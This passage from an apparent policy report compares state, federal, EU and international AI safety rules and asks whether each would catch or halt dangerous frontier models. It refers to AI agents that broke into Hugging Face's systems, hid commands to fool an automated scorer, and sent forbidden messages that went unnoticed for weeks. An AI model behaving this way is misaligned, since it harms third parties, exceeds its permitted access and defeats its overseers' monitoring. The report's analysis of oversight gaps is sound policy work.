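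The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered and 0.002% for one that takes in $50 billion, so bad publicity is probably the greater deterrent. The law requires a company to describe how it uses outside evaluators but doesn't require it to hire any, and it gives no official the power to stop a model.

### Would the law have covered the Hugging Face attack?

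Under SB 53, an incident that harms people or property is critical only if it causes death, injury, or damage on the scale of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack caused none of these, but it could still qualify if a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception would have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to produce it.

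Lawyers could argue either way about whether the attack had to be reported. Some of OpenAI's agents disguised commands to fool the automatic scorer, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. If the attack qualified, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it, 15 days after realising its agents were responsible. The deadline runs from discovery, so the ten weeks in which the agents' forbidden messages went largely unnoticed would not have counted.

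The public might have learned nothing from such a report, because California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from its public records law, although the state must publish anonymised totals every year from 2027. The whistleblower rules protect only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so a researcher like Jacob Coxon might not qualify.

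The threshold of 10^26 operations may leave a bigger gap. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations than that. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if it had trained one model above the threshold. But the duties to publish assessments and report incidents apply to frontier models, and the law only encourages developers to report incidents with smaller ones.

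This problem is likely to grow as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed to reach the same ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Those projections may be overestimates, since Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing power used for Claude were usually too high. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition.

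### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use much of California's approach, including the $500 million revenue threshold for the main duties.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
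| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules. This may matter more than the shorter deadline, because officials who deal with AI companies every day could update some requirements without waiting for legislators.

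*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Illinois was the first state to require independent audits. The Illinois Senate Democrats add that companies will have to publish the audit reports with sensitive parts removed. But the auditor checks whether a company has complied with the law, not whether its models are safe.

The audits also start late for anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast of fully automated AI research in 2027.

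Crowell & Moring point out that all three laws cover any developer whose models are available to users in the state, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world. But a state attorney general would find it hard to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no American offices, and even harder to recall a model that people had already downloaded.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome, or penalising states that have them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) expected states to challenge any concrete steps to carry it out. The order did not stop New York from finishing its law or Illinois from passing a stricter one. Congress could still override both laws and California's SB 53, which by its own terms does not apply where it conflicts with federal law.

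### A voluntary federal scheme

Federal testing of frontier models began with agreements between the government and individual companies. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let officials examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation coordinates the reviews.

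Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June went further. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process in four steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
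3. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together choose the partners who get early access.

The order explicitly does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models. It is mainly about attackers using AI to break into American systems, so a model that was poor at hacking but likely to deceive its developer might not be covered. The 30-day review period leads up to a planned release, so it would not apply to a model that a company intended to keep for its own researchers.

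### The models that went dark

Ten days later the government showed that it could stop a model without a licensing law. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control directive covering its two most advanced models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes the directive's instruction to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5" by foreign nationals.

Export controls normally keep sensitive goods and technology from leaving a country, but Anthropic could comply with this one only by switching both models off for everyone, because it had no way to check the nationality of so many users (Small Wars Journal, *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, 2026). Rasser (*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026) counts 18 days of shutdown and dates Fable 5's return to 30 June, though other accounts give 1 July.

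Security fears prompted the order, but its basis is disputed. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described one view that the government had at best overreacted, because other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the abilities that alarmed it. At worst, according to this view, the order was another attempt to punish Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

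Whatever the motive, this is the clearest example of a government halting a frontier model. The halt was fast, and Anthropic obeyed the order. But the order only restricted who could use two finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. It also did not apply to other developers, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, less than two weeks after Fable 5 became available again.

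Rasser argues that the government has no trusted, standard way to evaluate a model's risks and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. An official who suspects a serious fault has to choose between pressuring the company in private and taking an emergency measure that cuts off users around the world. That could make officials hesitate when the evidence is strong but incomplete, and it gives companies little idea of what would get a model restored.

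### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these events amount to a licensing system that Congress never approved. He makes this argument most fully in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), published by Lawfare in October, lists what was still unknown about the system, including which models it covers.

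Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing regime. The important evidence is OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI said the government had asked for the limited launch, which Sam Altman called "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

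A licensing system needs a rule about which products require approval, an official who grants it, and a penalty for going ahead without it. The NSA's classified threshold may serve as the rule, and the administration's go-ahead looks like approval. Anthropic's experience gives other companies reason to fear a penalty, even though it was not a punishment for refusing a review. A company in OpenAI's position might reasonably think it had little choice.

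Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, also reached this conclusion in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). When Trump signed the order, Ball had argued that it would establish "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

The difference between a request and a requirement still matters legally, though. Just Security, another legal publication, argues that the administration could not require permits without a statute and that courts would quickly block an attempt. A company willing to risk a fight could therefore refuse a review and challenge whatever the government did next, but none seems to have tried. Two episodes in one summer are a small sample, and OpenAI may have agreed partly because it shared the government's concerns.

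The system lacks the features that make licensing tolerable, such as published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Conner warns that a president could secretly give early access to a political ally, or hold back one company's model while approving a rival's.

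He still wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and court review, and he thinks another administration might legitimately have restricted Anthropic's models too. People worried about extinction have a further reason for concern about the present system. Nothing obliges officials to act on evidence that a model is dangerous, so a power that depends on a president's mood may go unused when it is needed.

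### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's new name for AI in general. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later reports list under its parent company, SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

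1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or getting into systems it should not.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

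The accord covers more of the problem than the state laws do. It names alignment and unintended hacking, and it applies during training, when the summer's worst behaviour began to appear. But it has the least legal force. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Dario Amodei called it only "a start". The text leaves room to turn the measures into law later.

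The first deadlines came on 3 December. By 31 December, each company should have an internal monitoring team and an outside auditor. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that deadlines for board reviews and control standards follow in January. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January, so companies have to hire auditors a month before they agree on what the auditors should check. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that there is no penalty for missing a deadline.

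The companies will also choose and pay their auditors. Financial audits work the same way, but the law makes financial auditors liable for some failures, and regulators can inspect their work. AI auditors under the accord face neither liability nor inspection. If an auditor finds a serious problem, it reports to the company's board, which can decide to continue.

An internal team can be ignored just as easily. Basu writes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord would send such warnings to a board committee as well as to executives, which is an improvement if the committee is really independent.

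California law may give the accord a little force. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that falsely claimed to have the accord's controls in place might therefore break the law, even though adopting them is voluntary.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these measures that combines binding duties, outside testing and a published legal power to take a model off the market. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Many of the Claude models below California's threshold may well be above the EU's.

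Developers of such models must test them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

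A voluntary code of practice gives companies a way to show that they comply. It explicitly covers loss of control and sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show by other means that it meets the same duties.

The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for one violation.

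The Act's main gap is in research, because it generally excludes work on a model before the model reaches the market. The code calls for signatories to assess risks while developing models they plan to sell, but a model intended only for a company's own researchers could fall outside the rules. A European official might therefore have had no clear authority over the system that did most to cause the Hugging Face attack.

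The Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, including Chinese and American developers, but a developer that stays out of the European market can ignore the rules. The Commission also can't stop companies from training models elsewhere. Withdrawing a model from Europe would protect Europeans from misuse of that model, but they would be as exposed as anyone else to an AI takeover that began in a laboratory in California.

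### Declarations without enforcement

International agreements are meant to fill that gap, but so far they consist of promises. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

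The alerts could be useful even without enforcement. Hugging Face spent days investigating an intrusion before OpenAI recognised that its own agents were responsible, and a shared warning system might shorten such delays. But the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, did not sign, so the agreement does little about the race between them. Google and Meta did not sign either, although both had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier.

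On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. His call is not binding, but it sets a deadline by which governments can be judged, and the UN includes both the United States and China. Writing the framework may be easier than agreeing on inspections, since a government that let foreigners examine its best models would have to trust them with commercial and military secrets.

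The table gives each measure's position in early December 2026. "Internal models" means models that a company is training or using before any release.

| Measure | Binding? | Covers internal models? | Independent testing? | Can anyone order a halt? | Binds foreign rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Partly, through confidential risk summaries | Not required | No | On paper, if Californians can use their models |
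| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Partly | Not required | No | On paper, if New Yorkers can use their models |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027 | Partly | Audits of compliance from 2028 | No | On paper, if people in Illinois can use their models |
| June 2026 executive order | No | Only models offered for review before release | Yes, by the government, for hacking ability | No | No |
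| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | Yes | Barely; they restrict access by foreign nationals | Not required | Yes, but only of access | No |
| White House Accord | No | Yes, during training | Auditors hired by the companies | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Partly; excludes much research | Yes, if the Commission orders it | Yes, of availability in the EU | Yes, if they offer models in the EU |
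| Paris Call | No | Not specified | "Where appropriate" | No | No |
| UN call for a framework | No | Not yet decided | Proposed oversight only | No | No |
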